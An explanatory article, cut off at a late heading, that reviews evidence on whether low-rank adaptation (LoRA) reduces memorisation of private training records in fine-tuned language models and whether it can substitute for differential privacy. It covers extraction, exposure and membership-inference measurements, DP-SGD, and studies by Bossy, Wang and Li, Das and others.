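# Does low-rank adaptation stop fine-tuned language models memorising individual training records, and can it replace differential privacy?

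## Background: LoRA, memorisation and differential privacy

Fine-tuning takes a language model already pre-trained on a very large body of general text and trains it further on a smaller set of examples, to improve its performance on a particular task or subject. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights, so it needs fewer computing resources. It has recently attracted interest because models tuned this way also seem to reveal less of the text they were tuned on. Researchers disagree about how well this protects people and whether it can replace differential privacy, the standard mathematical guarantee of privacy.

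The question matters because fine-tuning data are often private. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) mentions personal medical records and internal company documents. A hospital might tune a model on its clinical notes so that it writes summaries the way the staff do, or a firm might use years of company email. Removing names first helps only partly. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on a collection of medical records in which none of three off-the-shelf de-identification tools removed everything it should have. The model is trained on whatever stays in the text and may later reproduce some of it.

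### What LoRA trains

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry of every matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to leave each original matrix $W_0$ alone and to learn a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is $d \times k$, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W_0$, so the two can be added, but $BA$ is "low-rank" because each of its columns is a weighted sum of the same $r$ columns of $B$. For an input $x$, the layer's output is $W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$, where the constant $\alpha$ scales the correction.

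Training usually starts with random Gaussian values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so their product is zero and the model begins exactly where pre-training left it. Let $G$ be the gradient that full fine-tuning would use to update $W$ and reduce the error. Up to a constant, the gradient for $B$ is $GA^\top$ and the gradient for $A$ is $B^\top G$. Because $B$ starts at zero, the gradient for $A$ is zero at first, and the first step changes only $B$. In one variant, frozen-A LoRA, $A$ keeps its random values throughout training.

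*Lora Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (Malekmohammadi and Farnadi, 2026) uses GPT-2 small as its example. The model's attention matrices are 768 by 768, with 589,824 weights each. LoRA trains $r(d+k)$ weights per matrix, which at rank 16 is 16 × 1,536 = 24,576, or about 4% of the full number. Developers often adapt only some of the matrices, so the share of the whole model is smaller still. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the trained share to about 0.01% and the stored file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. People commonly share this small file, called the adapter. They can also add $BA$ to $W_0$ permanently, and the merged model runs as fast as the original.

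Training few weights may not stop LoRA from memorising individual records. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a network of about 600,000 weights on five megabytes of financial news, to which they had added one sentence containing a social security number. The network was far too small to memorise all the news, and they stopped training before it overfitted. It still completed the number when given the sentence's opening words and the number's first three digits. Rank-16 LoRA on two matrices in each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers trains nearly as many weights (589,824). The two cases differ in many ways (the older network also had to learn English with those weights), but the number of weights alone cannot settle whether LoRA memorises, so memorisation has to be measured directly.

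### Three ways to measure leakage

**Extraction** is the plainest form of memorisation, in which the model writes out its training text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that many later studies share. A string is extractable if the model produces it when given the text that directly precedes it in the training data and always picking the most likely next token (a word or a piece of one). For example, if the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the prompt "My phone number is" brings back "555-6789", the number is extractable. In practice, the researchers test whether the model reproduces the next 50 tokens, roughly 25 words, exactly.

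An exact-match test misses a continuation that differs from the training text by even one word. Bossy and colleagues therefore also count a continuation as memorised when its BLEU score is above 0.75. BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Either way, the result depends heavily on the prompt. In the 2022 experiments, a six-billion-weight model reproduced 33% of the test sequences from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token one. These are not rates for the data as a whole, because the sample deliberately over-represented text that occurs many times in it. Text placed before the prompt may matter too. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) sets up a test that keeps the prompt fixed and puts a related document, an unrelated one or nothing before it. Some continuations are also easy to guess, so testers need a comparison with a model trained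 on different data to avoid mistaking good guesses for memory. GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset, completed about 6% of the same sequences, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that was trained on them.

**Exposure** picks up traces too faint for extraction. The tester plants a canary, a made-up record with a random secret in it, in the training data. After training, the tester lists every secret that could have stood in that place, in order of the probability that the model assigns to each, and looks up the rank of the real one. With $|R|$ possible secrets,

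$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. A code ranked first has the maximum exposure of 13.29, one ranked 100th has an exposure of 6.64, and one ranked 5,000th has an exposure of 1. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker working down the list would need.

The measure comes from the 2018 work with the social security number. In another experiment from that work, Carlini and colleagues planted the canary "The random number is 281265017" in the training data, and it ranked as the most likely of a billion candidates. But the most likely first digit after "The random number is" was 0, not 2, so someone who typed in that prompt and took the most likely digit at each step would have missed the number, even though the model had clearly memorised it.

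Two teams that plant their canaries differently could report very different exposure for the same training method, so a low reading needs as much care as a high one. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' queries, with canaries in which the model had to write a customer's name and a four-digit reference in its answer. When the training input showed the reference, the model learned to copy it, and the median exposure, tested with the reference hidden, stayed below 1.2 even after 64 repetitions. When the reference was blacked out in the training input, the median reached the maximum within 16 repetitions. In a smaller model, moving the same eight appearances of each canary from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised the median from 3.26 to 6.80.

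In a **membership inference** attack, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model trained on it. Membership alone can be damaging. If a model learned only from patients with one disease, for example, membership reveals the diagnosis. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, describe the attack as a game. A challenger trains a model, tosses a coin and, depending on the result, gives the attacker either a training record or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker queries the model and guesses which it was. The simplest attack measures the loss, which is the model's error on the record, and treats a low loss as a sign of membership.

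Attacks of this kind usually give each record a score, and two common measures summarise how well the scores separate training records from outside ones. The AUC is the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random outside record, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The second measure is the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. Suppose the attacker has 1,000 training records and 1,000 outside records, and sets the threshold so that only 10 outside records score above it, a false positive rate of 1%. If 200 training records also score above it, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate is 20%.

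The true positive rate at a low false positive rate is often the more informative measure for privacy. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses randomly about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. The second is useless in practice, but the first is a serious privacy breach for the people it identifies, even though its AUC is only about 0.51. Conversely, the simple loss attack on an image classifier reached 60% accuracy but found no training records at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

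### Why the measures can disagree

One would expect a model that looks leaky on one of these measures to look leaky on the others. It often doesn't.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained thousands of GPT-2-style models and ran one of the strongest known membership inference attacks. It compares a model's loss on a record with the losses of many reference models, some trained with the record and some without. Of the 1,000 records that the attack scored as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. None of the 713 could practically be extracted. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing even the most extractable one once.

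Membership inference can succeed where extraction fails because it depends on how much training changed a passage's probability, while extraction depends on the probability itself. If training raises the probability that the model will write a passage from $10^{-30}$ to $10^{-20}$, a good membership attack may well detect the ten-billion-fold change, but in practice the model will never produce the passage. Text that someone has extracted, however, must have been in the training data, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out. Exposure is also a relative measure, because it compares the secret only with other candidates. A code can rank first of 10,000 even if the model will nearly always continue the sentence with something other than a code.

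Membership inference can perform near chance on average even when a model reproduces personal data from some of its training documents. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) tried to infer membership from text sampled from Pythia models, a family of openly released language models. The samples did not significantly improve the AUC of a simple classifier that used only the documents' text, so by that measure there was no leak. Maricato then took 500 training documents, each containing an email address or telephone number, prompted the largest model with the text just before it, and drew 32 continuations. For 83 of the documents (16.6%), the model produced the exact address or number, which it did not do when the prompt came from elsewhere.

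Both of these experiments concern pre-training, so their rates are weak evidence about fine-tuned models. The reasons behind those rates apply equally to fine-tuning, however, and comparisons of fine-tuning methods have already produced a similar conflict. Wang and Li report that Mireshghallah and colleagues, using membership inference and exposure, had earlier found that tuning only a model's final layer leaked the most of the methods they tried. Wang and Li tuned just the last few layers, searched the model's output for plagiarised training text, and found almost none. The models and the exact layers also differed, so the choice of measure may not fully explain the reversal. Still, a claim that LoRA "leaks less" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

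### Differential privacy

All of these tests measure how well a particular attack did on a particular model. If the attack fails, a better one might succeed. Differential privacy (DP) avoids this problem by limiting what the training procedure can reveal, whatever the attack.

The definition compares two runs of the same procedure. Call the procedure $M$ and let it involve some randomness. Let $D$ and $D'$ be neighbouring datasets, identical except for one record. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, state the condition as follows: $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if for every such pair, and for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

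$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Here an output is a whole trained model, and $S$ can be any property of that model, such as "completes this patient's address". Suppose 1% of models trained without a certain record have the property. If epsilon is 1 (and ignoring delta), at most about 2.7% of models trained with the record can have it; if epsilon is 0.1, at most about 1.1% can. The bound holds in both directions, since either dataset can be $D$. Delta allows for a small probability that the bound fails, and Abadi and colleagues advise keeping delta below one divided by the number of records.

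Several details of this definition matter later on.

The probabilities in the definition of differential privacy (DP) come only from the randomness of the training procedure. The definition treats the data as fixed and allows for an attacker who knows every record except one. DP is therefore a property of the training procedure, and inspecting a finished model cannot establish it.

"Neighbouring" also has more than one meaning. For Abadi and colleagues, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi instead replace one record with another, which amounts to a removal and an addition, so the same epsilon gives a different guarantee under each definition. Both definitions concern single records, but one person may have several. The medical collection that Bossy and colleagues use holds 1,304 records on 296 patients, an average of more than four each. DP extends to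 groups of records, but the guarantee weakens as the group grows. If delta is zero, a bound of epsilon for one record becomes four times epsilon for four.

Two properties make DP practical. The first is composition. If several steps each satisfy DP, so does the whole sequence, and in the simplest accounting the epsilons and deltas add up. Training uses the data in thousands of steps, and without composition we couldn't calculate the total privacy loss.

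The second is post-processing, which means that no later computation on a private output can make it less private. The lecture notes *Lecture 3* give a short proof. Let $f$ be the later computation. For any set $S$ of final results, let $T$ be the set of private outputs that $f$ maps into $S$. Then $f(M(D))$ falls in $S$ exactly when $M(D)$ falls in $T$, and the DP bound already covers $T$. A hospital that has trained a model privately can therefore publish it, compress it or let strangers query it for years without weakening the privacy guarantee.

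Later computation on the output of $M$ preserves the privacy guarantee only if it uses neither the original data nor the hidden randomness of $M$, though it may use fresh randomness of its own. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have some condition. The true number is 412, the random noise is +3, and the hospital publishes 415. Anyone may round 415, plot it or combine it with other figures without weakening the guarantee. But someone who learns the noise can recover 412, so the guarantee holds only while the noise stays secret. In LoRA, the obvious source of randomness is the starting value of $A$. If $A$ stays frozen, a published adapter contains that value, so anyone who bases a privacy argument on the randomness of $A$ must specify who can see it.

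### DP-SGD

The usual way to get such a guarantee for a neural network is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary training method. It follows a recipe from the early work on DP. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, describe a trusted server that computes the true answer to a query and adds random noise before replying. The noise has to match the query's sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the answer. In DP-SGD the "answer" is the gradient, and each step of training, in the version by Abadi and colleagues, runs like this:

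1. Sample a batch. Each of the $N$ records enters it independently with probability $q = L/N$, so the batch holds $L$ records on average.
2. Compute the gradient for every record separately, and clip it. If its length exceeds a limit $C$, scale it down to $C$; otherwise leave it alone. With $C = 1$, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate, and divide by $L$.
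4. Update the weights with the noisy result, as in ordinary training.
5. Account for the privacy spent. After the last step, work out the total epsilon for the chosen delta.

Clipping limits the size of each record's gradient, which is otherwise unbounded. Without it, a single odd record, such as a note about a rare disease, may change the weights far more than the rest of the batch. After clipping, adding or removing any one record changes the sum by at most $C$, and the noise is always scaled to $\sigma C$. The update in step 4 does not weaken the privacy guarantee because, as *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) notes, it is post-processing of a gradient that is already private. The weights can be made public as long as the noise stays secret.

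The choice of accounting method makes a large difference to the privacy guarantee that one can claim. Abadi and colleagues give an example with 10,000 training steps in which each batch holds 1% of the data, with $\sigma = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The best general composition theorem of the time gave an epsilon of about 9.34. Their own method, which tracks the privacy loss in more detail, gave about 1.26 for the same training because it bounds the loss more tightly. For a given epsilon, the noise their theorem requires grows with the batch fraction $q$ and with the square root of the number of steps, so long training on a small dataset needs a lot of noise.

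Differentially private training makes the model worse and takes more computation. The added noise obscures patterns in the data, clipping limits how much the model learns from unusual records, and the training has to compute a separate gradient for every record. If LoRA already protected individual records by training few weights, a hospital could fine-tune a model without these steps.

### Three positions

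Some argue that LoRA is enough for most users in practice because it greatly reduces measured leakage with little loss of accuracy. This view draws on experiments like those of Wang and Li and of Bossy and colleagues, although Bossy and colleagues still call for further safeguards. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi go further, arguing that LoRA is differentially private by design, at least when $A$ stays frozen, because the random values in $A$ then disturb the gradients much as added noise would. Others hold that only a formal guarantee is enough and that LoRA alone does not provide one. In *LoRA and Privacy*, Hu, Düngler and colleagues (2026) prove that without added noise, LoRA's built-in randomness does not satisfy the definition of DP for any finite epsilon.

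## The case that LoRA protects well enough in practice

People who consider LoRA good enough for ordinary use argue that it leaks much less than full fine-tuning, though they don't claim that it guarantees privacy. In their view, a hospital that wants a tuned model can choose LoRA over full fine-tuning without giving anything up, and then has much less reason to accept the drawbacks of DP.

This evidence is more convincing if the researchers tried hard to extract the training text, and if LoRA reduces memorisation as much in other models and settings.

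### Letting the model write freely

An outsider who knows nothing about the training data can still prompt a model and hope it outputs training text. Wang and Li tried this on four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, fine-tuned on scientific papers from 2023, which are too recent to have been in GPT-2's pre-training data. They varied how often each record appeared, from once to 20 times, while keeping the dataset the same size, so a set of 1,000 examples might hold 500 distinct records twice each. Repetition is one of the most reliable ways to make a language model memorise, so this was a fairly hard test of the training method.

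The researchers generated 1,000 texts from each tuned model, prompting it with only the start-of-text token, and ran them through a plagiarism detector. The detector searches the training data for the documents most similar to each generated text, aligns them with that text, and sorts any overlap into three kinds: verbatim copying, paraphrase (the same passage with synonyms or a new word order) and "idea" plagiarism, which condenses or expands the original's main points.

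With full fine-tuning, models copied and paraphrased more when they were larger or had seen each record more often. Even in the smallest of the four models, the rate of paraphrase plagiarism passed 50% at 20 repetitions. With rank-16 LoRA, all three rates stayed near zero at every model size and repetition level.

The detector might have been too strict, so Wang and Li added a looser test. They used a second model to turn each text into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and then found the closest training text to each generated one. A similarity of 1 meant a perfect match, and they counted anything above 0.8 as close. After full fine-tuning with five or more repetitions, some outputs scored almost 1. After LoRA, even with 20 repetitions, scores clustered around 0.4 to 0.5 and the vast majority stayed below 0.8. The pattern held when they tuned GPT-2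 on conversations between patients and doctors, a kind of task that earlier researchers had found especially prone to memorisation. The median similarity reached about 0.7 with full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, while no LoRA output reached 0.8.

GPT-2 is old and small, so Wang and Li also tuned two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with one billion and eight billion weights, on the medical conversations. Fewer than five outputs from the larger model had a similarity above 0.8. In the smaller model, the median similarity was lower after tuning than before. But these runs used only LoRA, and without a fully fine-tuned Llama for comparison, we can't tell how much of the low leakage is due to LoRA and how much to the data, which had no repetition in this experiment.

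The evidence on accuracy is uneven too. On the scientific papers, full fine-tuning had the best ROUGE-L score (a measure of a text's overlap with a reference answer), with LoRA close behind. On the medical conversations, GPT-2 scored 0.081 before tuning, 0.084 after full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples and 0.082 after LoRA. Neither method changed the score much, so these results don't show whether LoRA learned the task as well as full fine-tuning.

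Wang and Li conclude that LoRA is efficient and may also preserve privacy. They leave open whether more advanced attacks would extract more training data. They also trained every method at the same learning rate, which may itself explain the result and needs separate tests. The sample size is another limit, because finding no copies in 1,000 outputs is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 copies per million outputs. That may be tolerable for a small internal tool, but a public chatbot could produce a million outputs quickly.

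### Prompting with the start of a patient's note

A more dangerous attacker already has part of a record. A former employee might remember how a patient's note begins, or a relative might have an old letter that quotes it. Bossy and colleagues tested this by inserting medical records into a much larger set of medical questions and answers drawn from entrance exams, research abstracts and students' flashcards. They repeated a random 30% of the records ten times, arguing that this is realistic because personal details recur throughout medical files.

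After training, they prompted each model with 10, 50, 100, 200 or 500 tokens from a record and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. Those 50 tokens were the same for every prompt length, so a longer prompt could not score better just because it led to an easier passage. They also ran the test before fine-tuning, when the models in the main experiment reproduced fewer than 0.06% of the passages verbatim. Practically every passage the models reproduced later therefore came from the fine-tuning.

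The main experiment used federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Three simulated participants each held one of the question sets and a share of the medical records. In each of five rounds, every participant trained the model on its own data for one pass, and the system averaged the three results into a new shared model. Although the participants exchange only weights, the shared model can still leak one participant's medical records to the others. After full fine-tuning, it did so at rates that Bossy and colleagues call alarmingly high.

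Memorisation was lower with LoRA than with full fine-tuning in every model compared, by a factor of up to ten. In the first round or two of training, a LoRA model sometimes memorised slightly more than its fully tuned counterpart, but the gap in LoRA's favour was widest in the last two rounds. The fully tuned models were also most accurate in those rounds, so a developer choosing the most accurate version would choose one from the stage where LoRA helps most.

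The team then merged all the data and trained in one place, as a single hospital would. LoRA again leaked less than full fine-tuning in every model, but both methods generally leaked more than they had in the federated version, so the tenfold figure is partly due to federated training. Even the lowest score in this experiment was more than ten times the score before tuning.

LoRA did not reduce accuracy much in either setting. The table shows the average accuracy Bossy and colleagues report over five medical benchmarks. The federated figures are from the final round.

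| Model | Full, one site | LoRA, one site | Full, federated | LoRA, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.1% | 42.2% | 44.5% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.5% | 54.9% | 57.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.9% | 49.8% | 51.1% | 49.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.1% | 60.1% | 60.2% | 60.8% |

LoRA scores at most 1.9 percentage points below full fine-tuning, and it scores higher in two of the eight comparisons. Gaps of about one point mean little, because the fully tuned Llama 3.2 3B scored 52.5% in these comparisons and 53.8% in another of the team's experiments.

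Bossy and colleagues tested whether full fine-tuning leaks more only because it runs too long, by plotting Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy against memorisation at each stage of training. LoRA had memorised less than full fine-tuning at similar levels of accuracy throughout. Stopping early helped both methods, since after a certain point the models memorised more without getting any better at the task. However, equal accuracy on medical questions may not mean that the two models learned equally much from the data.

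LoRA also reduced memorisation in other fields and in a much larger model, although the larger model's reduction ranged from threefold to almost none, depending on the dataset. On summaries of civil rights lawsuits, LoRA cut the BLEU-based memorisation score from 0.29 to 0.06 in the Llama model with 3 billion weights and from 0.55 to 0.17 in the one with 70 billion. On questions about company finances, the smaller model's score fell from 0.51 to 0.11, but the larger model's fell only from 0.55 to 0.50. The researchers suspect that the default settings they used for the larger model on that dataset suited it badly. On medical records that appeared only once, the larger model's score fell from 0.17 to 0.10.

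### How much depends on the rank and the model

If LoRA protects records because it trains few weights, then raising the rank should weaken the protection. Bossy and colleagues tuned Llama 3.2 3B at six ranks and found that raising the rank weakened protection a great deal (results below). "Near-verbatim" means a BLEU score above 0.75. The bottom row, which has no verbatim figure, comes from a separate experiment in which they fully fine-tuned the same model.

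| Rank | Repeated records, verbatim | Repeated records, near-verbatim | Unrepeated records, near-verbatim | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 6.2% | 1.7% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 21.1% | 37.9% | 2.6% | 51.1% |
| 128 | 37.4% | 51.1% | 3.1% | 51.0% |
| 256 | 49.0% | 58.1% | 3.5% | 54.2% |
| 1,024 | 49.8% | 62.3% | 4.1% | 53.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 62.4% | 4.2% | 53.8% |

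At rank 1,024, LoRA leaked almost as much as full fine-tuning. Few people use a rank that high, but 64 is not unusual, and at that rank the model reproduced a fifth of the repeated passages word for word. The low ranks that leaked least were also two to three points less accurate than full fine-tuning in this experiment. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because the team also lowered the learning rate and raised the scaling constant $\alpha$ as rank increased.

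Those other settings matter a lot. In the table, the model trained at rank 16 reproduced 6.2% of the repeated passages nearly verbatim. But rank 16 was also the study's standard setting, and when Bossy and colleagues trained the same model as a baseline for four further experiments, the figure was between 29% and 42%. Full fine-tuning gave 62%, so LoRA cut the leakage by a third to a half in these runs, compared with nine-tenths in the table. The researchers warn that LoRA can produce considerable memorisation if the learning rate is badly chosen. A developer who knows only that a model was tuned with LoRA at rank 16 therefore knows little about how much training data it will reveal.

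Wang and Li found milder effects of the same sort. In their small Llama model, a few outputs exceeded the 0.8 similarity threshold when they set $\alpha$ to twice the rank and turned off dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training so that the model can't rely too much on any of them. They recommend a moderate $\alpha$ and some dropout, which reduced memorisation with little loss of quality and sometimes improved quality.

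LoRA's benefit also depends on the base model. Bossy and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are the same size, on the same data. Under full fine-tuning, Llama 2 memorised more than Mistral. LoRA reduced memorisation drastically in Llama 2 and much less in Mistral, whether the training was federated or in one place. Part of the difference may be that Mistral had less memorisation to reduce. The researchers suspect the architecture, because Mistral uses a form of attention in which each token draws directly on only a limited stretch of the preceding text, and Llama 2 doesn't. They did not test that idea, so for now LoRA's benefit for a new model has to be measured on that model rather than predicted from its size.

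The two studies also differ on the effects of repetition and model size. In Wang and Li's GPT-2 experiments, neither made any visible difference under LoRA, whereas both increased leakage in the centralised experiments of Bossy and colleagues, who suggest that GPT-2 is too small for the effect to appear. The difference in attacks probably matters at least as much as GPT-2's size. Wang and Li let the models generate text freely, while Bossy and colleagues prompted them with up to 500 tokens of the record they were trying to extract. The near-zero rates from free generation are therefore a poor guide to what an informed attacker would find.

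*Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2025) supports the general finding for the broader family of methods that LoRA belongs to, all of which adapt a model by training relatively few weights. The researchers ran an off-the-shelf extraction attack on three language models tuned on two datasets, and repeated the work three to five times with different random seeds to make a lucky result less likely. The models carried lower privacy risks than ones with standard fine-tuning and remained reasonably useful. But certain design choices within these methods unexpectedly increased memorisation, so developers who alter the method can lose some of the benefit without noticing.

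### Do the leaks contain anything private?

All these tests treat every copied passage alike, although completing a phone number may do harm and completing a licence agreement does not. Das, Kolling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* that the usual measures therefore exaggerate the danger. They took 5,000 strings that earlier researchers had found a one-billion-weight Pythia model had memorised in pre-training, and asked GPT-4 where each had probably come from. Most looked like computer code, and many of the others like scientific papers. Typical examples were runs of consecutive numbers and boilerplate from web pages. In a survey about 100 of the strings, fewer than 10% of the participants judged them to contain private information.

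That finding is about pre-training on public text, and a hospital's fine-tuning data would contain far more private information. But it does suggest a better way to measure. Das and colleagues had GPT-4 mark the sensitive tokens in two fine-tuning datasets, one of simulated customer-service conversations and one of artificial student biographies. In a conversation about a lost parcel, the customer's name and order number are sensitive, but the request for them is not. In a survey of 40 people, 75% found the marking of the customer-service data accurate.

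They then measured privacy by the model's loss on sensitive tokens in the training data, where a high loss means that the model can't easily recall the details. They measured usefulness by its loss on ordinary tokens in conversations and biographies it had not seen, where a low loss is better. The separation matters because names and numbers are harder to guess than ordinary phrases. Early in training, a model's average loss over the whole text falls mostly because it is learning how customer-service conversations go. Someone who looked only at that average would mistake this for memorisation of customers' details.

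They used these measures to compare full fine-tuning, LoRA and DP-SGD on four models: Pythia 1B, Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained each model for 50 passes through its dataset. As a check, they measured how much fine-tuning reduced the loss on sensitive tokens, and the exposure of a canary they had planted ten times, "My ID is 34175".

Full fine-tuning was the least private on all three measures, and DP-SGD was the most private. LoRA was nearly as private as DP-SGD for most of the training but became less so towards the end, especially in the larger models. On usefulness, DP-SGD did well with the two small models but learned poorly with both 7B models, while LoRA did well with all four. LoRA worked best when $\alpha$ equalled the rank, and a larger $\alpha$ generally reduced privacy.

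LoRA also did much less damage to what the models could already do. Das and colleagues tested Gemma on three general benchmarks after tuning it on the customer-service data. On SciQ, a set of science questions, accuracy dropped by about 75 percentage points with full fine-tuning, about 70 with DP-SGD and 5 with LoRA. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the drops were about 30, 30 and 3 points. The tuning made fifty passes through one narrow dataset, and a sensible developer would stop long before accuracy fell as far as it did with the other two methods. Still, LoRA's tolerance of careless training is useful in practice.

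Das and colleagues conclude that LoRA mitigates privacy risks much as DP-SGD does, and that privacy need not come at a computational cost. They explain the likeness as follows. Let $g_i$ be the part of the gradient that comes from record $i$. DP-SGD clips this part and adds noise. LoRA can change the weights only in certain directions, so they model it as a projection $P$ that discards everything outside those directions. A projection can't lengthen a vector, so

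$$\lVert P(g_i)\rVert \le \lVert g_i\rVert$$

and the record has at most as much influence as it would under full fine-tuning. They add that sensitive details are rare in the data and may therefore tend to fall outside the directions that LoRA learns.

This is a plausible explanation of why LoRA might leak less on average, but a weak comparison with DP. The inequality doesn't determine how much of the record's influence the projection removes, and if $g_i$ lies entirely within the directions that LoRA trains, it removes none. The projection also adds no noise to hide the influence that remains.

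Das and colleagues tried DP-SGD at three noise levels and used the lowest in the final comparison. They chose it because it gave the best balance of privacy and usefulness, not to meet a target epsilon. Their experiment therefore shows that LoRA comes close to lightly noised DP-SGD on average measures of recall, but it gives little evidence of how LoRA would compare with DP-SGD noisy enough to give a small epsilon.

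Light noise may be all that most people need. Hong and colleagues found that weak differential privacy (with a large epsilon) was enough to mitigate existing data extraction risks without significantly compromising the model's usefulness. A large epsilon gives only a very weak formal guarantee. If it still stops the attacks that people can actually run, then a strong formal guarantee may require much more noise than preventing extraction does, and LoRA's mild restrictions might also offer substantial protection.

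I think that reading is fair within limits, but it supports LoRA with a little noise better than LoRA alone.

The researchers still had to add noise, and their finding applies only to extraction by attacks known at the time, not to other ways of learning about a record.

### Cheap, already in use, and easy to strengthen

The rest of the practical argument is that LoRA needs fewer resources. Das and colleagues found that LoRA takes about 0.65 times as much computation as full fine-tuning, while DP-SGD on all the weights takes about 1.33 times as much, roughly double LoRA's. DP-SGD also uses much more memory because of its per-record gradients. In the federated experiments of Bossy and colleagues, LoRA reduced the data that participants exchanged 130-fold. Many organisations choose LoRA for these savings alone, so any privacy it brings is an added benefit.

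DP, in contrast, takes deliberate work. Bossy and colleagues considered adding it but decided that the changes to their training system were beyond the scope of the project. One difficulty was that plain gradient descent trained their model far worse than Adam, their usual optimiser. This obstacle isn't fundamental, because Adam can also use noisy gradients without weakening the privacy guarantee. But a hospital's IT department is unlikely to find DP easy if a team of privacy researchers found it troublesome enough to leave out.

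Simpler methods can strengthen LoRA. Bossy and colleagues tried clipping gradients without adding noise. Lowering the clipping limit from the default of 1 to 0.0001 reduced near-verbatim reproduction of repeated records from 42% to 9%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 52.0% to 53.6%. A limit ten times lower reduced reproduction to 1%, but accuracy fell to 49.1%. They had similar success with the Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training error so that the model never learns a passage in full. At one setting, it reduced reproduction from 29% to 4%, while accuracy barely changed, from 55.0% to 54.9%. With full fine-tuning, the same setting reduced reproduction from 62% to 7%, but accuracy fell from 53.8% to 51.3%.

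Removing duplicates may help even more. In the team's full fine-tuning run, the model reproduced 62% of the repeated passages nearly verbatim, but 4% of the unrepeated ones. The LoRA baselines reproduced 2% to 3% of the unrepeated records. A developer who removes repeated records and then uses LoRA can therefore expect low extraction rates without DP, at least against this attack. However, duplicates can be hard to find because the same address or family history can appear in many notes that otherwise differ.

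A rate of 2% would still mean 20 passages in every thousand, and the low overall rate would not help the patients concerned. Bossy and colleagues accept this, and recommend LoRA as an improvement on full fine-tuning while saying that it should not be considered a panacea. They add that the only truly private solution is to train on data that people intended to be public.

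## The case for a formal guarantee

A hospital that measures a 2% extraction rate has learned only how one model responded to one set of prompts. Supporters of differential privacy (DP) think the hospital should be able to tell each patient how much her note can change what the model reveals, whatever an attacker tries and however unusual her illness is. A proved epsilon can support such a statement, which no test of a finished model can do.

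### One bound for every attack

The proof that DP limits every membership attack is short. Let $D$ be the training data with a patient's note in it, and $D'$ the same data without the note. However an attack works, it must end by answering "in" for some trained models and "out" for the rest. Let $S$ be the set of models for which it answers "in". The attack's true positive rate (TPR) is then $\Pr[M(D) \in S]$, and its false positive rate (FPR) is $\Pr[M(D') \in S]$. The DP condition holds for every possible set, so

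$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

This argument holds for any method the attacker uses, including one invented ten years from now and run with any amount of computing power. It also holds if the attacker knows every other note in the dataset. The bound is the same for a patient with a cold as for the only patient with a rare disease, whose note would normally be much easier to detect.

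Some real attackers come close to knowing every training record but one. The employee who assembled the dataset may remember much of it, and a participant in federated learning knows its own share. In *LoRA and Privacy*, Hu and colleagues tested plain LoRA against an attacker who could choose the target record and knew all the others. In 2,000 trials with an image classifier, the attack's AUC was above 0.99 at every rank from 16 to 512. They see no conflict with the reports of low leakage from LoRA, since an attack's success depends heavily on what the attacker knows and can do.

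Differential privacy doesn't stop a model from learning general facts. If a model is trained on hospital notes that show a drug often causes a rash, anyone can use it to guess that a patient on the drug has had one. The guess works equally well if her note was never in the data, so differential privacy doesn't count it as a leak.

### What a given epsilon allows

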